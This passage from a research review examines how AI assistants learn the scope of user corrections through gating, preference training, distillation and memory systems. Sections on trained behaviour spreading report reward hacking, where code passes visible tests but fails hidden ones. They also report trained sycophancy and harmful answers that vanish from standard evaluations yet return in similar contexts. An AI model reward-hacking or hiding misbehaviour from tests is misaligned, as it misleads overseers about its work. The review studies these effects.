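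On ZsRE, that last rule was right 0% of the time. The near-scope questions in this version of ZsRE often ask something else about the same subject, so they contain the subject's name and the rule applied the edit. Embedding similarity scored 90% on this dataset.

Zhang and Huang conclude that no single test of relevance works everywhere. For corrections, a classifier's high score is therefore only as informative as the near-scope cases used to test it. A classifier that looks for the word "client" would do well if every near-scope case were an email to a colleague, but it would fail when the user asked for a long report about a client.

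### Gates for behaviour since 2025

More recent work applies gates to behaviour as well as facts, but mostly to behaviour that developers have chosen in advance. One approach is activation steering, which changes a model's output by adding a fixed vector to its internal state as it writes. *GAPS* (2026) describes two 2025 methods that gate this change. CAST turns it fully on or off, depending on how closely the model's current state matches a direction that represents the condition. DSAS applies it more or less strongly according to how much of the unwanted behaviour it detects. The two differ in much the same way as SERAC's cut-off and Murty's mixing formula.

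Steering normally requires one set of examples of the behaviour to encourage and another of the behaviour to avoid. A developer who wants to reduce toxic language can practically collect both, but a user who types "Keep it short" has supplied only one draft that was too long and, at most, one revision she accepted.

*ScopeMem* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to revise the actions of agents that operate phone apps. Here the scope was the set of steps where the agent's first choice was wrong. In 1,463 decisions, a network trained in the usual way fixed 196 mistakes but made 115 correct choices wrong. ScopeMem's network reads the agent's first choice before revising it, and its training penalizes changes to correct choices. It fixed 254 mistakes and made 49 correct choices wrong.

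The agent's own confidence was little help in deciding which revisions to keep. It scored 0.53 at telling ScopeMem's helpful revisions from its harmful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was moderately good at identifying the agent's mistakes, scoring 0.72. If this is also true of assistants, a system can't avoid over-application just by applying corrections whenever the model seems unsure of its answer.

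Other gates control the use of stored information. *Learning When to Remember* (2026) trains a gate for coding agents, after its researchers repeatedly saw an agent recognize a familiar-looking error, apply a stored fix and make things worse. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026), which concerns stored preferences rather than corrections, uses a gate to decide when an assistant should consult a user's history. It notes that a memory on the same topic as a request may be useless for answering it, for example because the user's preference has changed.

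None of these systems learned its gate from ordinary users' corrections. To train such a gate, researchers would need many corrections, each labeled with requests the user wanted it to cover and similar requests she didn't, and existing collections of chatbot feedback lack those labels. ScopeMem could learn its scope because its training data included a correct action for every step. The coding system by Zhou and colleagues does handle real corrections, but it has no such labels and instead prompts a general language model to work out each rule's scope.

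## Can a correction be trained into a model without spreading too far?

Developers can also train a correction into a model's weights, which removes the need for a memory or a gate like SERAC's. The model must then, for example, write short client emails but answer everything else as before. Ordinary training methods don't do this reliably because they were mostly built for behaviour that developers want everywhere.

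### Why fine-tuning spreads a correction

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples. Suppose a developer collects 500 requests for client emails, pairs each with a short email, and fine-tunes a model on them. Training lowers the average of

−log *π*(*y* | *x*)

where *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to request *x*. A model that learned "write short client emails" and one that learned "write short answers" could score equally well, because no example shows a request that still needs a long answer. The same weights produce the model's answers to every other request, so changing them for client emails can easily change the rest.

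A behavior can spread even when it is trained in only one situation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT picked up a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The rewards applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions. Yet as the creatures became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. The habit was still concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The habit came from a reward signal rather than a user's correction, but a correction trained the same way could also spread.

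### Context distillation and preference pairs

Context distillation is one of two common ways to turn a written correction into training data. Developers add the correction to the model's prompt, save the model's answers, and then train it to give those answers without the correction in the prompt. The method suits rules that always apply, such as "Always be nice!", an example from Stephan and colleagues.

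Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, a preferred one (*y*⁺) and a rejected one (*y*⁻). Its loss for each pair is

−log *σ*(*β* · [log(*π*(*y*⁺ | *x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log(*π*(*y*⁻ | *x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*))])

where *π*₀ is the model before training and *σ* converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was at the start and the rejected one less likely. A small *β* lets the model move a long way from where it started. With *β* at 0.1, doubling the first probability and halving the second lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.63, so training keeps pushing.

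Both methods use only the requests in the training set. If the correction applies to all of those requests, the model again gets no examples of when not to apply it.

### How C3PO builds its examples

C3PO, the method that Stephan and colleagues propose, adds those missing examples. It starts from a single sentence of feedback and builds its training data in five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of requests where the correction might matter.
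2. GPT-4 writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each category.
3. The system takes unrelated prompts from a public collection of instructions.
4. The model that will receive the correction answers all the prompts as it normally would.
5. The same model revises its in-scope answers to follow the correction.

The categories are deliberately a little broader than the correction's scope. For the correction about Python code snippets, one category was "Data structures in various languages", which can also include questions about C++.

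Training then minimizes a loss with three parts:

*L* = *L*(DPO, in-scope) + *λ*₁ · *L*(fine-tuning, unrelated) + *λ*₂ · *L*(fine-tuning, near-scope)

The DPO part trains the model to apply the correction, with the revised answer as preferred and the original as rejected. The other two parts are ordinary fine-tuning on the model's original answers, which discourages the model from changing them. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much these two parts count.

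Stephan and colleagues found that both weights had to be above zero, and set *λ*₁ to 0.2. Raising *λ*₂ above 0.1 made the model follow the correction much less often on in-scope prompts and barely reduced over-application. This is probably because near-scope prompts are so similar to in-scope ones that training the model to keep its original behavior on near-scope prompts also preserves that behavior on in-scope ones.

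They also worked out what the DPO part would produce if training reached its optimum. Let *π*⁻ be the original model and *π*⁺ the same model when it revises an answer to follow the correction. The result is

*π*\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *π*⁻(*y* | *x*) · (*π*⁺(*y* | *x*)/*π*⁻(*y* | *x*))^(1/*β*)

Suppose the original model writes a short email 30% of the time and the revising model does so 60% of the time. With *β* at 0.1, the value they used, the optimum is a model that almost always writes a short one. In theory, DPO can therefore exaggerate a correction, which would make a mistake about scope more noticeable. Actual training stopped well short of this optimum.

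### The prompt writer sets the scope

GPT-4 has set the scope of the correction by the end of the second step. Its interpretation of "Keep it short" determines whether an email to a colleague becomes an in-scope or a near-scope example, and the later steps train the model to follow that classification.

GPT-4 had little room to misread the scope in the experiment because the researchers used only corrections designed to apply in some contexts and not others, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." Their instructions for writing prompts have a slot for a "topic", such as "texting my boss Jared". "Keep it short" has no topic, so the user or another model would have to supply one before C3PO could start.

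GPT-4 can also put a prompt on the wrong side of a clear boundary, so the instructions for near-scope prompts require it to check its list. In a worked example from those instructions, the topic to avoid is the quality of Airbus planes. The first list includes an article about an Airbus crash caused by a quality issue, and the revised list changes Airbus to Boeing.

### What the experiment found

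Stephan and colleagues tested 100 corrections, half written by them and half by GPT-4. They applied each one separately to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. For 14 corrections on things like length, they used simple rules to check whether the new answer followed the correction better than the original did. For the rest, GPT-4 made this comparison on a scale from −1 to 1.

In-scope adherence is the average of these scores. Out-of-scope change is the average absolute score over near-scope and unrelated prompts. The overall score weights high adherence and low change equally.

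| Method | In-scope adherence | Out-of-scope change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.59 |
| Correction in the prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.58 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| Context distillation with out-of-scope examples | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
| DPO alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

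Putting the correction in the prompt worked best in-scope, but it also changed many out-of-scope answers, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply the correction only where it fitted. Asking the model to reason first about whether the correction applied halved the out-of-scope change, but it also made the model follow the correction much less where it did apply, so the overall score hardly changed.

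C3PO lost some in-scope adherence compared with prompting, but cut out-of-scope change by 70%. (The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 30%, which doesn't match.) Adding out-of-scope examples to context distillation reduced out-of-scope change slightly more than C3PO did, but lost much more in-scope adherence.

A model that ignored every correction would score 0.5 overall, with zero adherence and zero change, so DPO alone was worse than doing nothing. DPO is C3PO without the two parts that preserve the original answers, so its low score is the clearest evidence that those parts matter.

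The out-of-scope figures may overstate or understate how far a correction spreads. The model chooses its words partly at random, so two answers from the same untouched model can differ in how well they fit a correction. Because the measure ignores the sign, these differences add up instead of cancelling out, and some of C3PO's 0.150 may be noise. But averaging near-scope and unrelated prompts can hide a larger change on the near-scope ones.

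The test also can't show whether the scope was right, because the in-scope and near-scope test prompts came from the same GPT-4 categories as the training prompts. If GPT-4 misunderstood a correction, the training data and the test would both contain that mistake. The results therefore show that training can keep a correction within a scope that someone has already defined.

### Several corrections at once

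C3PO trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This makes it possible to train each correction separately and add the results together. Stephan and colleagues tried this with ten pairs of corrections. The combined models followed both corrections about as well as models trained on only one, and their behavior changed no more in situations where the corrections didn't apply.

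This is convenient for an assistant whose user keeps correcting it, and it should make a single correction easier to remove. But ten pairs are little evidence of what happens with 40 corrections, or with two that conflict.

The researchers also tried a stricter way to preserve out-of-scope behaviour, by training the model to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next word instead of training it on the original's answers. In-scope adherence fell substantially. They suggest the model may need some freedom to make subtle changes outside the scope to learn the correction inside it.

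### Training on what users say back

Since 2025, researchers have trained models on far more feedback than C3PO used, including real conversations. Most of these methods specify what a model should learn from a message, but not which situations it should apply to.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used chats from WildChat, where 26.51% of user messages were new attempts that included feedback. They had a model rewrite the answers users had complained about, then used DPO to train on pairs of original and rewritten answers. Each pair came with a "persona", a summary of that user's preferences. The persona limits which users a correction affects, but not which of their requests. This matters because, as Jin and colleagues observed, some users wanted step-by-step reasoning in maths but quick takeaways in everyday advice. A persona could record that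 difference, but one that said only "likes concise answers" would omit it.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewriting. Their method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own behaviour when it has extra information. Let *o* be the user's next message. For each word or part of a word *yᵢ* in the model's original answer, the method calculates

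log *π*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*) − log *π*(*yᵢ* | *x*)

where both probabilities also depend on the words before *yᵢ*. Suppose the model opens an email with "Hey", and the user asks for a more formal tone. If "Hey" had a probability of 30% without that message and 3% with it, the difference is −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely. If the user instead changes the subject and asks "What is 27\*4?", the differences are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

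This is a sensible way to ignore messages that aren't corrections, but it doesn't limit how far a real correction spreads. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that the request for a formal tone makes the model more formal in later work emails. For this example they show only the training signal, and training on it could make emails to friends more formal too.

They do measure how quickly the method adapts to a simulated user who likes concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. But every request was for a summary and the preference applied to all of them, so the test couldn't show whether the model would also apply it where it didn't belong. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted quickly, so a user who notices that a correction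 has spread too far may be able to undo it with further corrections.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) trains an agent while people use it. A separate judge model decides whether a user's reply contains a useful correction and, if so, condenses it into a hint for training. In one experiment, three simulated users shared a model: a student who wanted homework without typical AI formatting, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. On average, the model needed 10.3 sessions to satisfy each user without a reminder, compared with 15.0 when it trained for each user separately.

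The three preferences are compatible, so a model that gave everyone long, warm answers in plain prose could pass all three tests without learning which preference belonged to which task. Wang and colleagues would need users with conflicting preferences to show that the model had learned this distinction.

Another approach keeps the feedback as an input. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model on requests with the feedback placed in front of them. Later, a user can put the feedback they hope to give, such as "correct, efficient and compact", in front of a new request. This offers a way to apply a lesson to one request and not to another, though someone still has to decide when to apply it.

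Other methods train on feedback from an AI judge. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have a model answer again after seeing the judge's comments and train it to do as well without them. The loss doesn't restrict where the model applies what it learns. This seems normal for the field. In a survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) list the persistence of feedback used in training as "All future interactions" and do not include scope among the four open challenges they discuss.

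### What newer forms of distillation preserve

Newer work on context distillation checks for side effects, but mostly by testing whether the model can still do other tasks. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports a version that trains medical and safety instructions into small models. It outperformed the older form both on the target tasks and on tasks unlike those in training. But a model could keep all its ability at maths and still start giving curt explanations.

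One reason for the side effects is that the trained model lacks the extra information given to the model it copies. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, explain that copying choices that depend on a hidden hint can make a model drift and reason worse on unfamiliar problems. Corrections could cause a similar problem. For example, if the hidden information is that a client reads email on a phone, the trained model sees only a request for an email and a short answer, so it may learn to write short emails to people at desks too. Jukić and Titov's proposed penalty limits how much the model changes overall but doesn't distinguish between in-scope and out-of-scope requests.

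More detailed feedback can limit which parts of an answer change. Kara and Ersoy (2026) found in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* that a critique matched to each step of a model's reasoning changed only the parts where the reasoning failed. Similarly, "The third paragraph is too long" could help a model leave the rest of a draft unchanged, but it wouldn't indicate which later drafts to shorten.

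A model can also generalize too little from its training. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) re-examined the coding results of the method that Kleine Buening and colleagues built on. The original evaluation had reused the training problems, and when the researchers kept some problems out of training, the method didn't generalize to them. A correction that failed in this way would be under-applied. The model would shorten emails like those in its training data but write a new one at full length.

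### How far trained behaviour spreads

The most direct recent measurements come from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models to show a behaviour under one system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), then tested them under other system prompts. One behaviour was mentioning goblins, as in OpenAI's case. Another was "reward hacking", which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones.

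This experiment used "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. The researchers then tried two ways to preserve the original behaviour. One, which they call replay, adds the original model's answers to requests without a system prompt to the training data, much as C3PO adds original answers. The other trains the model to match the original model's probabilities, like the stricter constraint that failed in C3PO.

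| Model and behaviour | Rate under other prompts, ordinary fine-tuning | With replay | With matched probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 39.4% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 50.5% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.5% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.1% | 25.0% | 24.5% |

Both methods greatly reduced the spread, and the behaviour stayed about as common or became more common under the training prompt. Preserving behaviour in one other context was enough to protect many more. The stricter method also worked about as well as replay, so its failure in C3PO may not be general. Separating contexts was probably easier here because each had its own system prompt, while C3PO's model had to distinguish between similar requests.

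Zhao and colleagues also found that, across 120 trained models, a behaviour tended to spread less when the model's internal state under the training prompt was further from its state under the default prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Most users correct an assistant in an ordinary chat, which is close to the default, so their corrections may be especially likely to spread.

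Preserving the default behaviour can also suppress the trained behaviour where it is wanted. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on coding problems, a similar constraint reduced reward hacking from 49.8% to 0.2% even under the training prompt. That is a good result for reward hacking, but if the behaviour were a user's correction, the model would have failed to learn it.

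A trained behaviour can spread beyond its intended scope even if it rarely appears in standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies models that give harmful answers on many subjects after training on insecure code. When only 10% of the training data was insecure code, the harmful answers disappeared from the standard evaluation but returned when prompts resembled the coding context. In another experiment, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger a persona the model had learned in training. Requests just outside a correction's intended scope also share features with the training examples, so tests on unrelated requests could miss much of the correction's spread.

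Earlier training can also make later lessons spread further. Zhao and colleagues first trained models to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained them to be sycophantic under a particular prompt. The gap between the sycophancy rates under that prompt and under other prompts fell from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points. The size of this effect varied between behaviours, and nobody has tested it with users' corrections. If it also occurs with corrections, training an assistant on each one as it arrives may make later ones spread too far, even if the assistant judges their scope correctly.

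## Can a language model judge the scope of a correction itself?

A scope classifier needs labelled examples, and C3PO needs someone to settle the scope before training starts. A general language model needs neither, because a developer can give it the correction and a new situation and ask whether the correction applies. Stephan and colleagues tested a small model and found that asking for this judgement and the answer in a single prompt worked poorly. Many recent systems split the work across several model calls, some when the user makes the correction and some when a later request arrives.

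### An early example with a robot

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 in this way to control a robot arm. Suppose someone asks the robot to put scissors in a closed drawer, and it reaches for the scissors first. The person says, "You should open the drawer first." GPT-4 classifies the correction as being about the plan, not the arm's movement, makes a new plan, and looks for a lesson to keep, such as that the robot can grasp only one thing at a time.

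When a robot system called DROC gets a new task, it uses GPT-4 to pick out earlier tasks with similar descriptions. It then compares images of the objects, because words alone may not show which lesson applies. For example, a grip that the robot learned on a drawer with a knob doesn't work on one with a horizontal handle, though people call both of them drawers.

On new tasks that called for an earlier lesson about planning, people had to correct DROC 0 to 0.67 times on average, depending on the type of lesson, compared with 1 to 1.5 times for a version that simply reused old plans. The test covered only seven pairs of tasks, with three trials each. The researchers chose each new task because the lesson applied to it, so the test couldn't show whether DROC also applies lessons where they don't belong. DROC's design makes this likely for users' preferences, which it can retrieve for any task.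 For example, it would still retrieve "The user prefers milk to Coke" when she asks for drinks for her guests.

### When to make the judgement

A model that judges a correction's scope immediately has to guess what the user will ask for later, but if it waits for the next request, it may have only a short note about the original exchange.

If the system keeps the whole exchange, waiting for the request is better in principle. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *HabitusMem*, which describes a memory system for stored preferences. Let *c*(*h*) be a note written from the history *h* alone, and *w*(*h*, *q*) a note of the same maximum length written from the history and the request *q*. Then

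min *E*[loss with *w*(*h*, *q*)] ≤ min *E*[loss with *c*(*h*)]

where each side is the expected loss with the best possible way of writing the note. The proof is short. Any method that uses only the history is also a method that sees the request and ignores it, so seeing the request can't make the best result worse.

Waiting for the next request before writing a note about a user's preferences can make the result much better when space is short. Suppose a user may or may not want short emails and British spelling, with all four combinations equally likely. The note has room for a single yes or no, and the next request will depend on just one of the two preferences, with equal probability. If the note is written in advance and records the length preference, the assistant has to guess about spelling, so it is wrong a quarter of the time overall. If the note is written after the request arrives,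 it can record whichever preference matters, so the assistant is never wrong.

The proof assumes that both notes are based on the same history, so it doesn't cover a system that has kept only a summary. HabitusMem keeps the raw conversations and writes new notes for each request, which takes roughly 17 seconds on one GPU.

A model also has to learn to use the request. HabitusMem trains a small language model to write the notes, which a larger model reads. On PersonaMem-v2, a test of personalized question answering, the larger model Qwen3.5-397B answered 53.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly with these notes. Accuracy fell to 40.0% when the researchers hid the request from the trained note-writer. Without the training, showing the note-writer the request made little difference. Accuracy was 38.3% without the request, 39.3% with it, and 40.1% with an irrelevant question about history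 books in its place.

Sometimes even the request doesn't contain enough information. If a user asks for "an email to Dana", the assistant may learn that Dana is a client only when it opens her contact details. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system for agents that handles such cases. When a user corrects the agent, a model identifies the point in the task where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake, and links the rule to that point. In later tasks, the system checks again for matching rules after each step, as new information comes in.

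The system handles formatting rules differently, giving them to the agent at the start of every task, because a search for similar text can't find them. A rule such as "include USD next to amounts" has nothing in common with a question about a particular company. "Keep it short" would probably count as a formatting rule, so the agent would see it before every task and would have to tell from the wording where it applied.

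### One correction in TellOnce

TellOnce, a coding system by Zhou and colleagues, judges scope both when it learns a rule and when it uses one. In one of their examples, a developer says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed."

A model first reads the developer's message without the rest of the session and decides whether it might contain something worth learning, leaning towards yes when in doubt. If so, a second model call uses the recent part of the session to work out what the message refers to. It lists what the developer rejected, what she still accepts, and what rule she may have in mind, supporting these with exact quotations from her message. A further step checks this list, as a hypothesis, against her words. This makes it harder for the system to invent a requirement, though a model can still read too much into a real quotation.

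The system then decides whether the rule should last and where it applies. Here the developer said "in this project", so it stores a rule for that project. It wouldn't store an instruction such as "for this refactor only, add no dependencies", because that is limited to the current task. If the scope remains unclear, the system doesn't activate a rule.

Next, the system compares the new rule with the ones it already has. It can reuse, revise, replace or split an old rule, and it attaches an exception to the rule it modifies. If the developer once asked for concise answers, "be detailed this time" leaves that rule unchanged, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. The system removes a requirement only if she explicitly takes it back.

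Where possible, TellOnce also prepares an automatic check for the rule and tries it on three to nine invented examples. Suppose the code retries a connection once, and a comment explains that an old proxy drops idle connections. Deleting the comment but keeping the retry breaks the rule, while rewording the comment obeys it. The rule doesn't apply to an edit in another project. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers. The system activates the check only if those labels match the expected answers and the check gives the right result on every example.

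These examples can show that a check misrepresents the rule, but not that the rule has the wrong scope. If TellOnce had recorded the rule as applying to every project, it could count deleting such a comment in another project as a violation, and all the labels might still agree.

When the developer starts a later task, a model reads the request along with the scope and conditions of every active rule, in batches of up to 32 rules, and selects the ones that apply. The agent receives those rules in full, with a reminder that the developer's current instructions take precedence. As the agent works, the checks can block an action or require the agent to revise its output.

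### How much the scope judgements contribute

Zhou and colleagues' diagnostic, which used one developer's coding sessions, suggests that the whole process helps. From 142 records of corrections and the behaviour that had violated them, the researchers selected 19 tasks with 29 preference checks and tested six models. Average compliance was:

- 31.6% without any rules
- 42.5% with memories retrieved by Mem0
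- 55.0% with all the rules
- 54.0% with only the relevant rules
- 70.1% with the relevant rules in TellOnce's form, including automatic checks

The last two conditions used the same relevant preferences, so the 16-point difference came from how the rules were written and checked. The preference also applied in every check, so an agent that followed all its rules everywhere would have scored perfectly.

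The main experiments used three simulated users, who corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks and then said nothing during the test tasks. ClawArena tests agents on long series of questions about a shared set of files, and the part of MemoryArena used here tests travel planning. The table shows the percentage of test questions on which the agent violated at least one applicable preference. PGMem was the best of the rival memory systems.

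| Test and model | No memory | PGMem | All TellOnce rules as text | Selected rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
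| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

The full system had the lowest violation rate in every row, but selecting the relevant rules accounted for little of the improvement. Selection lowered the rate by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points compared with giving the agent every rule. On ClawArena, checking and repair then lowered it by another 15 to 16 points.

These results are weak evidence that TellOnce judges scope well, because the violation rate counts only violations of preferences that apply. An agent that followed a rule where it didn't apply would be penalized only if this broke another preference or made the task go wrong. The small effect of selection isn't evidence of poor judgement either, since an agent that receives every rule can still decide which ones apply.

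### When the user states the scope

Zhou and colleagues also tested the scope judgements directly. They took 24 behaviours that recur in real correction logs and worded each in eight ways, which gave 192 instructions. The wording determined whether the instruction should last, where it applied, and whether it was clear enough about when to act.

With Gemma 4 31B, the system rejected all 48 instructions that were only for the current task and held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. It accepted 113 of the 120 instructions that should have become standing rules. It got the whole decision right, including the scope and the triggering condition, in 175 of the 192 cases, compared with 173 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 160 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

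Current models can evidently recognize a scope that the user states, such as "in this project." The test doesn't show whether they can infer the scope of a correction like "Keep it short," which doesn't state one.

Later corrections were a little harder. In 16 cases from the logs of three real users, the system had to decide how a new correction should change the existing rules. It chose the right kind of change in 15 cases, but both the right kind of change and the right rule in only 13. Most of the errors involved several similar rules, any of which the user could have been correcting.

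The system also became less accurate at selecting rules for a new task as the library grew. With 47 rules, it found 93.3% of those that applied, and 84.8% of the rules it gave the agent were relevant. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 80.0% and 70.2%. The test had only 16 tasks, but Chen and Wang found the same trend for other kinds of memory.

### When the model has to infer it

Real messages are often more ambiguous than the invented instructions. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) gave models an earlier message and a later request, then asked whether to keep the information from the earlier message permanently, use it only in its original context, check it against an outside source, or ask the user. For example, "Use APA for this report" shouldn't affect an unrelated report. The messages included preferences, policies and facts about the world as well as one-off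 corrections.

On 70 cases written for the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right action 81.4% of the time, only slightly above the 80% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer for each type of case. Its accuracy fell to 52.9% when it had to call a tool, such as one that writes to memory, instead of naming the action. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the tool format may not fully explain the drop. Still, a model that answers correctly when asked about scope may not act on that answer when it is running a memory system.

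Li and colleagues also built 36 cases from real messages in WildChat, each paired with an imagined request 30 days later. People found these harder to judge. Two annotators had agreed on 94% of the written test cases, but they agreed on only 74% of the real ones they both considered usable. In the final labels, 21 of the 36 messages applied only in their original context. Choosing that answer every time would have scored 58.3%, but neither of the two main models tested on these cases, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B, scored above 47.2%. Both models are small, and the researchers didn't test Claude on the real messages.

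A single message may not contain enough evidence, but a model can also look for patterns across a user's earlier corrections. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 756 histories of conversations between an assistant and a simulated user. In one, a researcher wants her paper to focus on classical methods when she writes with Dr. Chen and on computational ones when she writes with Dr. Park. She never states these preferences outright, but complains about the assistant's drafts until it gets them right. The model then has to infer what she wants when a new request names one of the two colleagues.

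None of the ten models did this well. In the best results, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 49.1% of what the model inferred matched the user's actual preference, and it recovered 64.6% of what she wanted. These figures rose to 69.6% and 84.5% when the model saw only the relevant earlier conversations. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in telling which earlier complaints applied.

Kim and colleagues read 50 of the worst answers from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and found that 86% used a preference from the wrong context. Models also did better when the relevant conversations came late in the history, which suggests that they relied too much on what the user had said most recently. Such a model might write a client email based on last week's complaint about a report instead of an older complaint about client emails.

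In CUPID, seven of the ten models scored above 9 out of 10 for following the user's preference when the researchers told them exactly what it was. But in the coding diagnostic, agents often ignored rules they had been given. A CUPID task requires a single answer that satisfies one preference, while a coding agent has to follow its rules through many steps.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better. But CUPID is easier than real use in one respect, because every request names the person, place or thing that determines the preference. A user who asks for "an email to Dana" may not mention that Dana reads on her phone.

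### Following a scope that is written down

A correct scope helps only if the model that writes the answer applies it. Each HabitusMem note has four fields: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope, and its status, which records whether the user has since changed or withdrawn the claim. For example, a note about an oat milk order might have the scope "this delivery only".

Lu, Guo and colleagues tested these fields with short invented histories. In one set of ten, the user had a preference that applied only with a partner, then asked about a situation without the partner. The notes recorded the condition all ten times. With these notes, Qwen3.5-397B answered all ten questions correctly, compared with seven when the notes had no separate fields. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only two correctly, even though its notes stated the condition. Both models answered every question correctly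 when the preference did apply, so a test without the out-of-scope questions would have shown no difference between them.

Both models did badly with preferences the user had withdrawn. The notes marked all ten preferences as retracted, but Qwen answered only one question correctly and DeepSeek two. If corrections work the same way, an assistant may record that a user said "forget what I said about short emails" and still write short emails.

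HabitusMem's training may also bias its notes towards broad scopes. Each example in its main training data began with a note giving the preference relevant to the request, and the template for that note always included "scope: always". The model did record the conditions in the invented histories, which stated them plainly, but it might fall back on "always" when the evidence is vaguer.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested whether rules from corrections interfere with tasks they weren't meant for. In one scenario, an agent with no memory always behaved correctly. Adding any of three simpler versions of their system made it fail every time, and adding a fourth made it fail more than half the time. With the full version, it never failed. On the eight scenarios about scope, some of which concern whose correction applies, the full version scored 96% and the agent with no memory scored 50%. However, eight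 scenarios is a small sample, and the same team designed both the system and the test.

They also tried adding a one-sentence reason to each rule. Scores stayed the same or fell slightly on every model, because the models sometimes used the reason to decide against following the rule. The reason for a correction may still be the best clue to its scope, since a system could use the reason to work out the scope and then give the agent only the resulting rule. But if the scope is wrong, the agent is less likely to notice, because it can't compare the reason with the situation.

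A rule with the wrong scope can cause many errors on a small set of questions. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns experts' corrections into reusable rules. The researchers simulated the corrections by supplying the right answers to 299 questions, so the system had no user's wording to interpret. On 1,201 other questions, the rules raised the system's F1 score on derived values from 77.9% to 84.9%. But for one group of 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, the system reused a rule it had learned for a neighbouring group, and F1 fell from 100% to 5.9%.

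## Where do current assistants misjudge the boundary?

Most tests of where assistants go wrong use stored preferences instead of corrections. In a typical test, researchers tell a model that the user likes spicy food, describe a situation in which she should order something mild, and check what the model recommends. Some of the findings should apply to corrections too, because once a memory system has saved a correction as "prefers short answers", a model that reads the note later can't distinguish it from a stored preference.

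Other findings may not apply to corrections. The preferences in these tests mostly concern content, such as food or films, so they matter to relatively few requests. A correction like "Keep it short" could change almost any answer, which gives an assistant more chances to over-apply it. The tests also present each preference as a lasting fact about the user, while a correction may have been about one draft. And the researchers use common sense to decide when a preference should apply, whereas the scope of a correction depends on what the user wanted, even if that is unusual. The tests are therefore better evidence of which kinds of mistakes assistants make than of how often they would make them with corrections.

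### The same request in two situations

The most direct test is PairPref, a set of 1,227 paired cases that Lu and colleagues released in September 2026. It covers 45 preferences and eight kinds of circumstance, including the user's physical and emotional state. In one pair, the user likes food hot enough to numb her mouth and asks, "What should I order?" In one case she has a bowl of noodles to herself, and in the other she is sharing it with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The model has to infer that the companion's hiccups call for a milder dish.

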